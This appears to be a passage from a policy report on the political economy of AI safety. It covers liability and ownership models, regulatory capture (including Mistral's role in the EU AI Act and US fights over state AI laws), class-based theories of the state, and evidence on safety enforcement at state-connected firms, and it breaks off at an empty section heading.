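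Strict standards also reduce profits, so clients may stop using the AI model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is generous to regulators. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one client, weak safety rules could backfire.

When an AI developer's clients do some safety training of their own, subsidizing the clients makes the final product safer, while subsidizing the developer mostly shifts safety work from the clients to the developer. Governments that back AI usually support developers, so their money may buy less safety than they expect.

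If a government divides existing liability for accidents between a provider and its clients, only the fees change, because the provider passes its share on to the clients. New liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Under Ball's proposal, developers could opt into oversight by government-authorised private certifiers in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In Tsoy's model, shifting that liability to customers would do no harm, but cancelling it would weaken the incentive to invest in safety, and the certifiers' standards would have to make up for the loss. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that SB 813, a similar California bill, would let firms certify themselves and then use the certificate as a defence in court.

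Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. Its accidents are small and frequent, and more data reduce them predictably. A catastrophe could cost more than the provider and all its clients are worth, and most of the victims might never have bought anything from them. The fee a travel agency negotiates would not reflect such a loss. The case for government action is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risks than for chatbot errors, but the model cannot be used to estimate how much safety spending catastrophic risks would justify.

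### Would public ownership make AI safer?

If private firms underinvest in safety, the state could own them instead. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses when that would help. Its argument starts from the fact that no contract can specify everything that matters about a service, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

Suppose a manager can spend $3 million of effort to find a way to save $10 million on testing, and the lost quality costs the public $9 million. The change leaves society $2 million worse off. A private owner makes it anyway, because it keeps the saving and the public bears the loss. A public manager needs the government's consent, and the two bargain over the $1 million that remains after subtracting the public's loss from the saving. The manager's half would not cover the $3 million of effort, so the manager does not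 cut testing.

If the lost quality is instead worth only $1 million, the change is worth making, and a private owner makes it. A public manager could get half of the $9 million net benefit, or $4.5 million, but only if the government needed that manager to carry out the idea. If the government could get half the benefit by hiring someone else, the manager's share would fall to $2.25 million, which is less than the effort cost. Public ownership therefore prevents harmful savings, but it also discourages useful ones and, for the same reason, improvements in quality.

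Hart and colleagues conclude that private owners always have lower costs, but that their quality may be higher or lower. Public ownership does better when the harm from cost-cutting is nearly as large as the saving, provided that new ideas matter little or public employees have good incentives to produce them. They favour private weapons makers because the government can specify in a contract how a weapon must perform, and because innovation is very important. They would keep armed forces public because a private owner could withhold them in an emergency and demand more money.

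The importance of innovation in AI favours private development. But nobody can yet fully specify a safe model, and private control over a system that could carry out cyberattacks raises the problem that Hart and colleagues see in private armies. Both are reasons for government control. A government could leave development in private hands and keep dangerous tests and military deployment under its own control.

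Their theory depends on who makes the decisions that a contract doesn't cover. A passive stake like the US government's in Intel leaves those decisions to the company.

The basic argument also assumes that the government wants what the public wants. If ministers care mainly about beating a foreign rival to a release, they will put up little resistance when a public manager asks for their consent to cut tests. How well public bodies comply with safety rules is a separate question, and there is evidence on it from other industries.

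Contracts with private firms need enforcement too. Hart and colleagues describe a 1995 riot at an immigration detention centre in New Jersey run by the company ESMOR. ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials on site. The immigration agency's own report shows that it failed to use its enforcement powers.

### How firms capture their regulators

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves it. An industry may want subsidies, but they attract new firms that take a share, so it will often prefer rules that limit entry. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

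Safety rules can also shield firms from competitors. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, apparently to protect their roads. Stigler compared the limits across states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, because trucks competed weakly on long hauls. States with better roads also allowed heavier four-wheel trucks, as we would expect if the limits were meant to protect roads, but for six-wheel trucks the effect of road quality was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railway station carry twice as much as trucks that competed with the railway between two stations.

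Later work softened Stigler's claim. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 version, officials weigh competing interests, so business does not always win. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that capture explains some cases and not others. Even a rule with real benefits can favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's example of drug testing, whose costs large companies can bear more easily than small innovators can.

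*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) explains how capture can work through information. Its model has a firm, a regulatory agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds out, and can then either prove what it found or pretend it found nothing. A low-cost firm gains from the agency's silence, because Congress then pays it as if its costs might be high.

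Suppose the agency's silence is worth $100 million to the firm, and a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $2. Such favours include future jobs, friendly relations and an absence of public criticism. The firm can offer favours worth up to $50 million to the agency. Congress must reward the agency's honesty by at least as much, or change the rules so that the firm gains less from silence. Laffont and Tirole find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress ignorant than when it benefits from the truth.

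An AI testing body could face the same temptation. If it found that a safeguard cost little after a developer had called it ruinously expensive, it could withhold the finding. Publishing the test results, or letting a second body repeat the tests, would make withholding findings less valuable.

Small groups with a lot at stake also organise more easily than millions of consumers. By this reasoning, firms should find it easier to capture their regulators in the United States than in China. Jernite and colleagues calculate that 15 large American companies with major AI interests were worth about 38 per cent of all US listed equity in June 2026, while a similar group of 16 Chinese companies was worth about 23 per cent. But China's government has other ways to favour firms, and the gap between these percentages does not measure political influence.

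### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

France was an early test of regulatory capture in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Mistral, a French AI company founded that April, had argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company, held shares in it and campaigned publicly against strict rules.

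A theory of capture would predict this, including the role of a former official with a financial interest. But the French government also had its own reason to protect Mistral, since it feared depending on American models. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Italy had no comparable company and still signed, which suggests that one firm's lobbying was not the whole explanation.

The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, and the strictest duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold few models had passed at the time. Open models below the threshold are exempt from some documentation duties. France lost the main argument but got terms that suited a small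 developer of open models. President Macron criticised the deal within days.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and released its strongest model without publishing the weights. Members of the European Parliament who had heard appeals to European independence and open models felt misled. The investment was small and gave Microsoft no control, so it doesn't prove that the earlier appeals were insincere. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act, and the company also signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with it.

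EU officials have since grown more cautious about regulating AI. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, and the AI Now Institute describes pressure on officials to apply existing laws more leniently. Mistral was at most one of many influences on this change, which also included elections and pressure from Washington.

### National security and American state laws

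In 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that regulating AI was essential and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that required the largest developers to document and review their most advanced models. OpenAI argued that AI should be regulated federally because of its importance for national security and competitiveness. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hesitant support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

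Licensing could have kept out new rivals, as Stigler would expect. The fight over SB 1047 fits that idea poorly, because the bill put its burden on the largest firms. Much of the industry wanted lighter rules, and capture can also take that form.

Appeals to security became more prominent in 2025. OpenAI told the White House that it faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Google described a global competition that policy would decide. The AI Now Institute reports that Google also planned to argue against an antitrust break-up on national security grounds. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

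The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic endorsed it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The developers had gained a powerful ally in the White House but had not captured Congress or California, and they disagreed among themselves about regulation.

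Abiri argues that dropping safeguards is not justified even on security grounds. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so gaining a few months would not produce a lasting lead. But a country that expects a decisive breakthrough might still value those months highly.

#### What if the firms mean it?

Developers may sincerely believe that their success protects the country. Many officials believe it too. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Juhász and colleagues also count dependence on foreign suppliers as an externality. A policy can enrich a company and still serve the public, so a company's profit from it is weak evidence of capture.

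Even sincere officials may end up serving the firms they regulate. Jernite and colleagues observe that American policy tends to treat the largest developers as the people who understand AI best. Officials who depend on those developers for information may adopt an honest but one-sided view of what safety costs.

Stigler's discussion of oil suggests that asking whether a cheaper policy would have met the stated goal is a better test than motive. The United States limited oil imports in the name of national defence, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. A tariff would have protected domestic supply more cheaply, because the treasury would have collected the profits that went to companies with import quotas. The choice of the more expensive method suggests that defence was not the main purpose.

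By the same test, replacing fifty state laws with a single federal safety standard would make sense on security grounds, because it would spare developers duplicated work without abandoning protection. The House moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal safety standard, so it would have served the industry's interests better than national security, whatever its supporters believed.

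### Predictions for safety, disclosure and exports

If the state is correcting market failures, we would expect its safety spending to go mainly to work that no firm can profit from, such as shared testing methods and research on catastrophic risks. It would also set standards for finished products as well as models, and keep them even when they hurt a favoured company. If the state is serving the firms it regulates, known as regulatory capture, we would expect safety money to go mainly to the developers. Rules would be light where rivals are hard to exclude, as with freely available foreign models, and heavier where compliance costs would keep new firms out. A costly safety rule that the leading domestic developers had jointly opposed would be evidence against capture.

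If the state is correcting markets, we should expect it to require firms to disclose comparable test results and accident reports, except for details that would help attackers. If it is serving the firms, they would share information privately with a friendly agency, and the public would get general statements that nobody could check. We should then expect firms and the agency to keep commercially embarrassing results secret as readily as dangerous ones.

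If the state is correcting market failures, it would restrict exports where a sale could harm people outside the transaction and allow free trade elsewhere. If firms have captured their regulator, those with good connections would get export finance and easy licences, while security objections would fall mainly on their competitors. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 do not fit a simple picture of an industry controlling its regulator. They could still fit capture by Anthropic's rivals, if those rivals sought the restrictions and avoided similar ones on their own equally capable models.

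## What follows if the state acts for the owners of capital?

Regulatory capture is a fault in particular institutions, and a better-designed agency might avoid it. But according to class-based accounts, governments in capitalist economies tend to favour the owners of capital, the people who own firms and live on profits, even when officials are honest and nobody has lobbied them. Writers in this tradition disagree about why, which affects what we should expect of a state-backed AI industry.

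### Why officials might favour owners

In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the political scientist Ralph Miliband argued that top state officials in several rich countries came mostly from the same class as business owners and had close personal ties with them.

The Greek political theorist Nicos Poulantzas thought these ties mattered little. In *The Problem of the Capitalist State*, he argued that the state's job is to hold together an economy run for profit, so whoever does that job serves the owners. The state may even do this job best when capitalists stay out of government, because it must sometimes act against some firms for the good of the rest. He called the state's freedom to do this "relative autonomy". Miliband, in *The Capitalist State*, replied that the theory amounted to "structural super-determinism". He objected that if the system dictates everything officials do,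 it hardly matters whether constitutional politicians or fascists are in power.

The American sociologist Fred Block specified a mechanism that Poulantzas had left vague. In a 1977 essay collected in *Revising State Theory* (1987), he starts from the fact that officials need tax revenue and public support. Both depend on economic activity, which depends on private investment. Owners can therefore restrain a government without agreeing on anything, because each one only has to decide whether the country looks like a good place to put money.

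Block traces what happens when a reforming government takes office, drawing on cases such as Chile under Salvador Allende. Investors expect inflation and sell the currency. If the government continues its reforms, money leaves the country, and officials impose controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. Firms then fear for their profits and stop investing. Unemployment rises, and the government gives way or falls. Conspiracies may occur, but the outcome does not require them.

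This veto is weaker during major wars and depressions. In a major war, military orders keep factories busy and the state controls the movement of capital. In a depression, investment is already so low that a threat to cut it means little. Block argues that states expanded most in these periods, usually under pressure from workers, and that officials afterwards kept the reforms that suited business.

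AI investment has become large enough for this argument to apply. *The Big AI State*, Brian Chen's 2026 brief for the research institute Data & Society, cites the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. The estimate probably overstates AI's contribution, since some of the money and electricity would have gone to other uses. But a government that expects a recession if data-centre construction stops has good reason not to alarm the people paying for it.

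The change of president in January 2025 gives a rough test of Miliband against Block. As the AI Now Institute points out, the Biden administration had already planned to remove obstacles to building AI infrastructure. It had also ordered agencies to lease federal land for it. The Trump administration continued both policies with different people in charge, which favours Block. But it dropped many of the conditions attached to federal support. Its new officials included Jacob Helberg from the defence software company Palantir and Michael Kratsios from Scale AI, which supplies training data. Personnel seem to have affected the conditions of state support more than whether the state gave it.

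### Low wages and the search for foreign buyers

The English economist John Hobson gave a different reason for states to favour owners, which bears directly on exports. In *Imperialism, A Study* (1902), he argued that British industry could produce more than the British public could afford to buy. Too much income went to wealthy people, who saved much of it and looked abroad for somewhere to invest.

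Suppose a country produces 100 units a year. Workers earn 40 and spend all of it. Owners receive 60, spend half and save half. Households therefore buy 70 units and firms buy another 20 for investment, which leaves 10 unsold. Foreigners can buy those 10 if the owners lend them the money, and the owners have enough to lend because they saved 30 and domestic firms needed only 20. If wages rose to 60, households would buy 80 units and firms 20, and the surplus would disappear.

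Hobson therefore wanted higher wages at home. He also thought conquest was not worthwhile for Britain as a whole, because its new tropical colonies were "poor and precarious markets" and its best trade was with rival industrial countries. Unlike mercantilists, who see nations competing for power, Hobson saw investors using the nation's power to find places to invest.

Klein and Pettis argue in *Trade Wars are Class Wars* that many trade disputes result from domestic policies that favour the rich over workers and pensioners. Benanav explains in *World Asymmetries* that they apply Hobson's reasoning to Germany and China, where underpaid workers cannot buy what they produce and the surplus savings feed credit bubbles abroad.

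Some Marxists reject this explanation. Weekly Worker's *Global savings glut* argues that the conflict is about profitability, not weak consumption. In the example, if the rise in wages cut profits so far that firms reduced investment from 20 to 12, the country would again have 8 units to sell abroad, and the pressure to export would remain.

Chinese computing fits Hobson's argument fairly well. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that many new Chinese data centres were underused, with operators renting out capacity for almost no profit or leaving expensive chips idle. President Xi Jinping had tried to slow investment, and foreign customers were an obvious market for the surplus. Yet Chinese developers were short of advanced chips at the same time. A country can have surplus data centres and still lack the kind it needs, so idle capacity does not mean that it will export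 its best computing power.

Phenomenal World also applies Hobson to the United States, which is harder to justify. The country imports more than it exports and borrows the difference, so it has no national surplus of savings to send abroad. In July 2025 Microsoft's finance chief said that demand for the company's AI services was still improving. Chen adds that foreign countries can offer land, as well as electricity that the American grid cannot supply soon. Much of the push to build American data centres abroad therefore comes from a shortage of electricity at home.

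The underconsumption argument better fits individual American firms that fear a future glut. Nvidia promotes "sovereign AI", its term for countries developing AI with their own infrastructure and data. The AI Now Institute interprets this as a way for Nvidia to find new buyers in case the largest cloud companies cut their orders.

### State capitalism and control of networks

Political economists used to reserve the term "state capitalism" for countries such as China and Russia. Ilias Alami and Adam Dixon use it for something every capitalist state does to some degree, which is to help private or public owners make profits. They argue that slow growth after the 2008 financial crisis led governments to do more of this through sovereign wealth funds, state-owned firms, development banks and industrial policy, and that some governments then copied others to keep up. On this view, American stakes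 in chipmakers and Chinese stakes in AI developers are versions of the same response, despite the two countries' different political systems.

In *The US–China rivalry and the emergence of state platform capitalism*, Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler extend the idea to digital platforms such as app stores and cloud services. They argue that the United States and China increasingly direct platform companies for their own geopolitical and economic ends. The companies get contracts, finance and protection from foreign regulators, and their home government gains potential leverage over everyone who depends on them. Amazon's cloud service showed how such leverage might work when it stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010 under pressure from American politicians. Governments have reason to use this leverage sparingly, because frequent use would drive customers away.

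If an exporting state wants its customers to depend on it, it should prefer to sell chips, cloud services and models as a package, since a customer who can replace one part can leave more easily. Open-weight models fit this theory less well, because users keep their copies even if they still need foreign chips. Phenomenal World therefore goes too far when it argues that these models leave dependence untouched.

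The sociologist Ho-fung Hung attributes the US-China rivalry to competition between the two countries' companies. In *Clash of Empires* (2022), he argues that American corporations lobbied for open trade with China in the 1990s because they expected to profit from it. Many of these corporations stopped defending good relations after Chinese firms, often with state help, began taking their markets, and Washington's policy hardened. *The new frontline*, by Alami, DiCarlo and colleagues, describes the resulting contest as one over global networks, including chip supply chains and digital platforms, rather than territory.

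Hung's argument also suggests that American companies will disagree over chip exports. A developer whose models compete with Chinese ones gains when its rivals cannot get chips, while a chip designer loses customers. Treating "capital" as a single interest therefore hides these disputes. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle both objected to the Biden administration's limits on chip exports. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded President Trump to let the company resume sales of its H20 chip to China, over the protests of security experts and former officials.

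### American AI policy as support for owners

Chen argues that the Trump administration is actively intervening in the AI industry, not simply deregulating it as is commonly thought. The administration is reducing investors' risks at home, opening foreign markets and buying shares in suppliers. It has ordered agencies to exempt more data-centre projects from environmental review and to offer loans, guarantees and purchase commitments. Exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the government an estimated $19 billion in 2025. That October, OpenAI asked officials to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

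According to Chen, these measures pass the risks of private investment to the public without giving it a matching share of the rewards. Households may pay higher electricity bills, and people living near a planned data centre have fewer chances to object. The US stake in Intel is a partial exception, because taxpayers gain if the shares rise, but Chen criticises it as ownership without any say over how the company behaves.

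A state can also use export support to encourage light regulation abroad. A July 2025 executive order created a programme to promote complete sets of American AI products abroad. It lets officials make support depend on whether the buyer's country has "pro-innovation" rules. A government that wants American computing power on good terms may have to limit its own safety requirements.

The AI Now Institute emphasises how companies justify such help. Industry groups cited the supposed race with China to oppose a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms well before they cited it to ask for subsidies. The institute argues that the race now makes the largest firms seem too strategically important to fail. That would weaken their incentive to be careful, because a firm that expects a rescue can take risks at public expense.

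Much of this evidence also fits the market account. A government might finance power lines because no single company would build enough of them, or help exporters because it fears Chinese influence. Chen acknowledges that the public sums were still modest in January 2026. The class reading is more convincing when support continues after its stated purpose has lapsed, or when officials remove the conditions that protected workers but continue the funding. The administration's AI Action Plan moved toward the second by rejecting "extraneous policy requirements" on subsidised chip projects. Under the previous administration, those requirements included child care for workers.

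### What the class accounts predict

If the state acts for the owners of capital, we would expect it to spend safety money first on threats to property and public order, such as bank fraud, theft of model weights and attacks on power grids. Workers would wait longer for protection from surveillance, an unsafe pace of work or sudden dismissal. A mercantilist government would also protect banks and power grids, so spending on them doesn't help us choose between the two accounts. A better test would compare two domestic harms of similar size, one borne mainly by firms and the other mainly by their employees. If the class account is right, more money should go to preventing the harm to firms.

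Block's version adds that workers gain protection when they can disrupt production or threaten officials at the polls. It also suggests that strict rules are more likely after an AI investment crash or during a war than during a boom. Companies may also ask for some rules. Block recounts the historian Gabriel Kolko's finding that America's largest meat packers wanted federal inspection in the early twentieth century because bad meat from smaller firms was endangering their exports.

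Catastrophic risks would threaten the owners of capital along with everyone else. But in Block's account, investors look at their own returns rather than at what their class needs to survive, so they may resist precautions that would protect them all. Officials would have to take the initiative, and they would hesitate if doing so might stop the boom.

If the state acts for the owners of capital, investors would probably learn about risks to revenue, and security services about dangerous capabilities, before workers or the public learn much about either. Firms would probably guard most closely any information that would help the other side bargain, such as how many jobs a system is likely to replace. They may also withhold information from the state. When the Federal Trade Commission asked 345 corporations for their 1973 profits by product line, 117 refused, including General Motors and General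 Electric. Block explains that large firms want government contracts and subsidies but fear that officials with detailed information will start directing their investment.

We would expect exports to absorb chips and data-centre capacity that owners cannot use profitably at home. Governments would promote sales hardest, and loosen export controls, when domestic demand weakens. A mercantilist government would respond more to a rival's gains than to weak demand at home. If Washington kept tight controls while American chipmakers had large unsold stocks, that would count against the class account, unless other American firms were benefiting from the controls.

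These predictions should hold less well in the Gulf. Rulers there have oil revenue that does not depend on private investors' confidence, and they do not face competitive national elections. Most private-sector workers are migrants with little political power. Under Block's theory, a Gulf state should therefore be freer to overrule AI investors but face little pressure to do so for workers' benefit. The state's need for American chips and foreign partners limits this freedom somewhat.

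### China's crackdown on its technology firms

Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government did great damage to some of the country's richest owners. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly accused Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop mentality". Days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi over data security, and banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects.

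Poulantzas's theory can partly explain this, but a theory in which the richest owners give the state its orders cannot. Other institutions funded about 98 per cent of the consumer and small-business credit that Ant arranged, so they carried most of the risk while Ant earned fees. Powerful platforms also charged fees to millions of smaller businesses. By restraining the platforms, the state could protect the banks and the rest of the business class from a few of its members.

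China's treatment of delivery riders fits Block's description of reform, in which officials make concessions while repressing the more radical organisers. In July 2021 regulators told food-delivery platforms to make sure riders earned at least the local minimum wage. Earlier that year police had detained Chen Guojiang, who ran a large informal network of riders.

Block would also expect falling investment to end the campaign. Share prices collapsed, growth slowed, and in 2022 officials began promising to support platform companies. In February 2025 Ma attended a meeting between Xi and business leaders. But the government tolerated heavy losses for more than a year before it changed course. It could do so partly because it controls the main banks and restricts the movement of money abroad, both of which weaken the investors' veto.

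The tutoring ban is harder to explain as a service to capital, since it destroyed most of a profitable industry. The government wanted to lower the cost of raising children, which might give employers more workers in twenty years, but that is a long time horizon for officials who, on this theory, worry about investment. A simpler explanation comes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol (1980), who argued that neo-Marxists gave too little weight to state and party organisations as independent causes. Miliband (1983), in *State Power and Class Interests*, quotes the related objection that a state has "a logic and interests of its own". The Communist Party's wish to remain in control explains the timing of the Ant decision, the concern about Didi's data and the later reconciliation with Ma better than any class interest does.

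The Chinese state is itself a large owner of capital and had an interest in defending its own banks, so the crackdown could still fit the theory. But if "the owners" include the party leadership whenever it overrules private owners, no evidence from China could count against the theory. It is more defensible to conclude that class interests limited how long the crackdown could last, while the party decided when it began and whom it hit.

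### Public stakes in AI developers

Public ownership of AI developers has supporters on the left and the right, which seems odd if the state acts for private owners, but their proposals differ in how much the public would get. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public half the votes in the largest companies, while Sam Altman's plan offers only a small stake. Chen notes that Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren tried in 2022 to let the government take equity in subsidised chipmakers. Their amendment failed, but a Republican administration later took such a stake in Intel.

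Small public stakes that leave the owners in charge are consistent with a class account. They may help the owners by giving voters a reason to want high share prices and light regulation. But the direct incentive would be tiny. Altman's proposed stake in OpenAI comes to roughly $125 for each American, so a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost each person less than $13. A much larger fund that paid a visible annual dividend might have more political effect.

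Sanders's bill would test the class account. If Congress passed it during an AI boom, over the opposition of most large investors, and the public's representatives then used their votes to delay profitable releases, that would be strong evidence against the account. If the companies accepted public money and kept control, as Intel did, that would be only weak evidence for it.

### What would count against a class account?

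Worker protections adopted in ordinary times may be evidence against this view. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. No war, depression or general strike forced the EU to adopt the ban. A defender of the view could reply that the ban costs business little, and could point to the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software. That reply is partly persuasive, because firms' costs were part of the case for delay. Stronger evidence against the view would be an expensive rule that benefited workers, offered no advantage to other firms and stayed in force after investment fell.

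Defenders can also say that such a rule serves capital in the long run by preventing unrest. Poulantzas's theory makes this reply too easy, because the state's relative autonomy can explain almost any decision against business. Block's theory is easier to test. It implies that officials will weaken the rule once popular pressure fades and investors become nervous. It also gives reason to expect the strongest controls when investors have the least to withdraw. If governments repeatedly tightened AI rules during booms and relaxed them after crashes, that would contradict Block's theory, even if the rules served capital's long-run interests.

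## Are state-backed firms held to lower safety standards in other industries?

American regulators have been slightly more lenient with publicly owned plants than with private ones, and Chinese companies with former officials in senior management have had far more worker deaths than other companies. Neither finding shows that a government shareholding makes a firm dangerous. Safety seems to depend more on whether inspectors are free to punish the firm and whether their agency must also help the industry grow.

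### Public and private plants under the same laws

American environmental laws apply to public and private operators alike, so the two can be compared directly. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro studied two of these laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11 per cent of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18 per cent of them government-owned. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, 89 per cent of them government-owned. They chose these types of facility because the public and private ones do much the same work under the same rules.

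They then compared facilities within the same state and year, adjusting for size or type, earlier violations, and income and unemployment in the surrounding county.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
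| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty for a Clean Air Act violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a Clean Air Act violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of the gaps are small in absolute terms. In a typical year about 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals violated the Clean Air Act, so a 9 per cent increase is about one percentage point. The gap is also about one point for high-priority violations, which are serious and often persistent, and about five points for fines.

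The monitoring violations are the best evidence of how well a utility is managed. A utility may exceed a contaminant limit because its river is dirty, but a missed water test or a late report is usually its staff's fault.

When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility under the Clean Air Act, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. Cities, counties and other local bodies owned most of the public facilities, including 302 of the 346 public power plants. The study is therefore mainly evidence of how state and federal regulators treat local governments, and much weaker evidence of how a national government treats a company that it hopes will beat foreign rivals.

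### Why governments go easy on other governments

Konisky and Teodoro assume that an operator obeys a rule when it expects to lose more, through penalties and other consequences, by breaking it than by obeying it. Public operators often find it harder to obey. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public one needs politicians to approve higher charges, and voters may object. A public operator also has less to lose by breaking the rule, because it has no shareholders who might sell and few competitors who might take its customers.

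Regulators have their own reasons to avoid penalising public bodies. A fine on a city's water utility takes money from the residents whom safety rules protect, and closing the utility would leave them without water. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy for polluting. Regulators may also sympathise with fellow public servants, or expect them to win on appeal. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative decisions over its Tellico Dam, then persuaded Congress to exempt the project. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

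In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warns that privatisation can bring its own problems, such as less accountability, and suggests giving public operators stronger incentives and more help to comply. Experience in India supports the idea that incentives can change without a change of owner. Several Indian states moved their coal plants into autonomous companies that the state still owned, and *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a finding that forced outages then fell by 25 per cent. But this is a gain in reliability, and a reliable plant can still break emissions law.

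### Former officials in Chinese companies

A firm can have political connections whether or not the state owns it. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied listed Chinese companies in mining, oil, metals, chemicals and construction between 2008 and 2013. It counted a company as connected if one of its top managers had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of equal or higher rank.

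Politically connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. After adjusting for size, industry, province, state ownership and other differences, Fisman and Wang found that the death rate was about three times as high at connected companies. Among companies that had a connected manager in some years but not in others, the rate was more than twice as high in the years with one.

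Connected companies tended to have more state ownership, but the size of the state's shareholding did not consistently predict deaths once Fisman and Wang accounted for connections and company size. This suggests that a manager's influence over inspectors matters more than who holds the shares, though the evidence is only modest because they did not set out to test the effect of ownership.

Connections seem to have kept safety inspectors away before an accident but not after one. Companies did not have to disclose safety violations, so Fisman and Wang searched Chinese newspapers for reports of serious ones. Among companies whose connections changed during the period, they found reports in 4.6 per cent of the years with no deaths and no connected manager, and in none of the years with no deaths and a connected manager. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it is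 weak evidence on its own. In years with deaths, the two rates were almost the same, at 16 and 15.8 per cent.

Connected companies were also more profitable, with a return on assets 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points higher. Skimping on safety could explain a fair part of this difference, since China required construction companies to set aside 2 per cent of project costs for safety, and chemical companies set aside about 0.7 per cent of revenue on average.

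In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies' shares fell by over 8 per cent relative to those of other companies, and the connected companies' extra profit disappeared the following year. In 26 cases a company lost its connected manager in the year after a death, but 19 of those managers found senior jobs elsewhere.

#### What changed when promotions depended on safety

Chinese provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules in 2005, which barred safety regulators and other local officials from promotion if they missed their safety targets. In provinces that adopted such a rule during the study, the death rate fell by 86 per cent at connected companies and by 30 per cent at the others.

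Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since the death rate across the whole sample dropped by about 70 per cent between 2008 and 2013. But after allowing for national trends, Fisman and Wang found that the rules removed almost all of the gap between connected companies and the rest. Part of the recorded improvement may be false, because a death target also gives officials a reason to hide deaths.

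Where the rules were in force, connected companies became much less likely than others to be fined for pollution. Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies had begun using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead of safety rules. A government that rewards officials for preventing one kind of harm may therefore need to watch for others.

#### Did the connections cause the deaths?

Fisman and Wang call their evidence suggestive, because companies choose whom to hire. Investors were more alarmed by accidents at connected companies, which counts against the possibility that companies expecting accidents recruited former mayors to deal with the consequences. Connected companies also made higher profits, which counts against the possibility that former officials are simply bad managers. Connected companies might report deaths more honestly, but the gap also appears in accidents that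 killed three or more people, which are harder to hide.

These checks do not rule out that a change of strategy both led companies to hire a former official and made them more dangerous. The promotion rules offer better evidence that lax inspection was at least part of the cause. If connected companies were dangerous only because of their strategy, it is hard to see why changing the inspectors' career prospects would have improved their safety so much more than that of other companies. However, provinces chose whether and when to adopt the rules, and those that depended more on coal mining were more likely to adopt them. A causal effect is probable, but its size is uncertain.

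### Regulators with a duty to promote

Inspectors may also hold back because the law makes their agency responsible for both promoting an industry and regulating its safety, an arrangement called a dual mandate. China's coal ministry once had to both increase output and keep the mines safe. The government moved safety enforcement to a separate administration in 2001, but the new body relied on local safety boards, and local officials still earned promotion through economic growth. More than 83,000 people died in workplace accidents in China in 2009.

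#### The US Atomic Energy Commission

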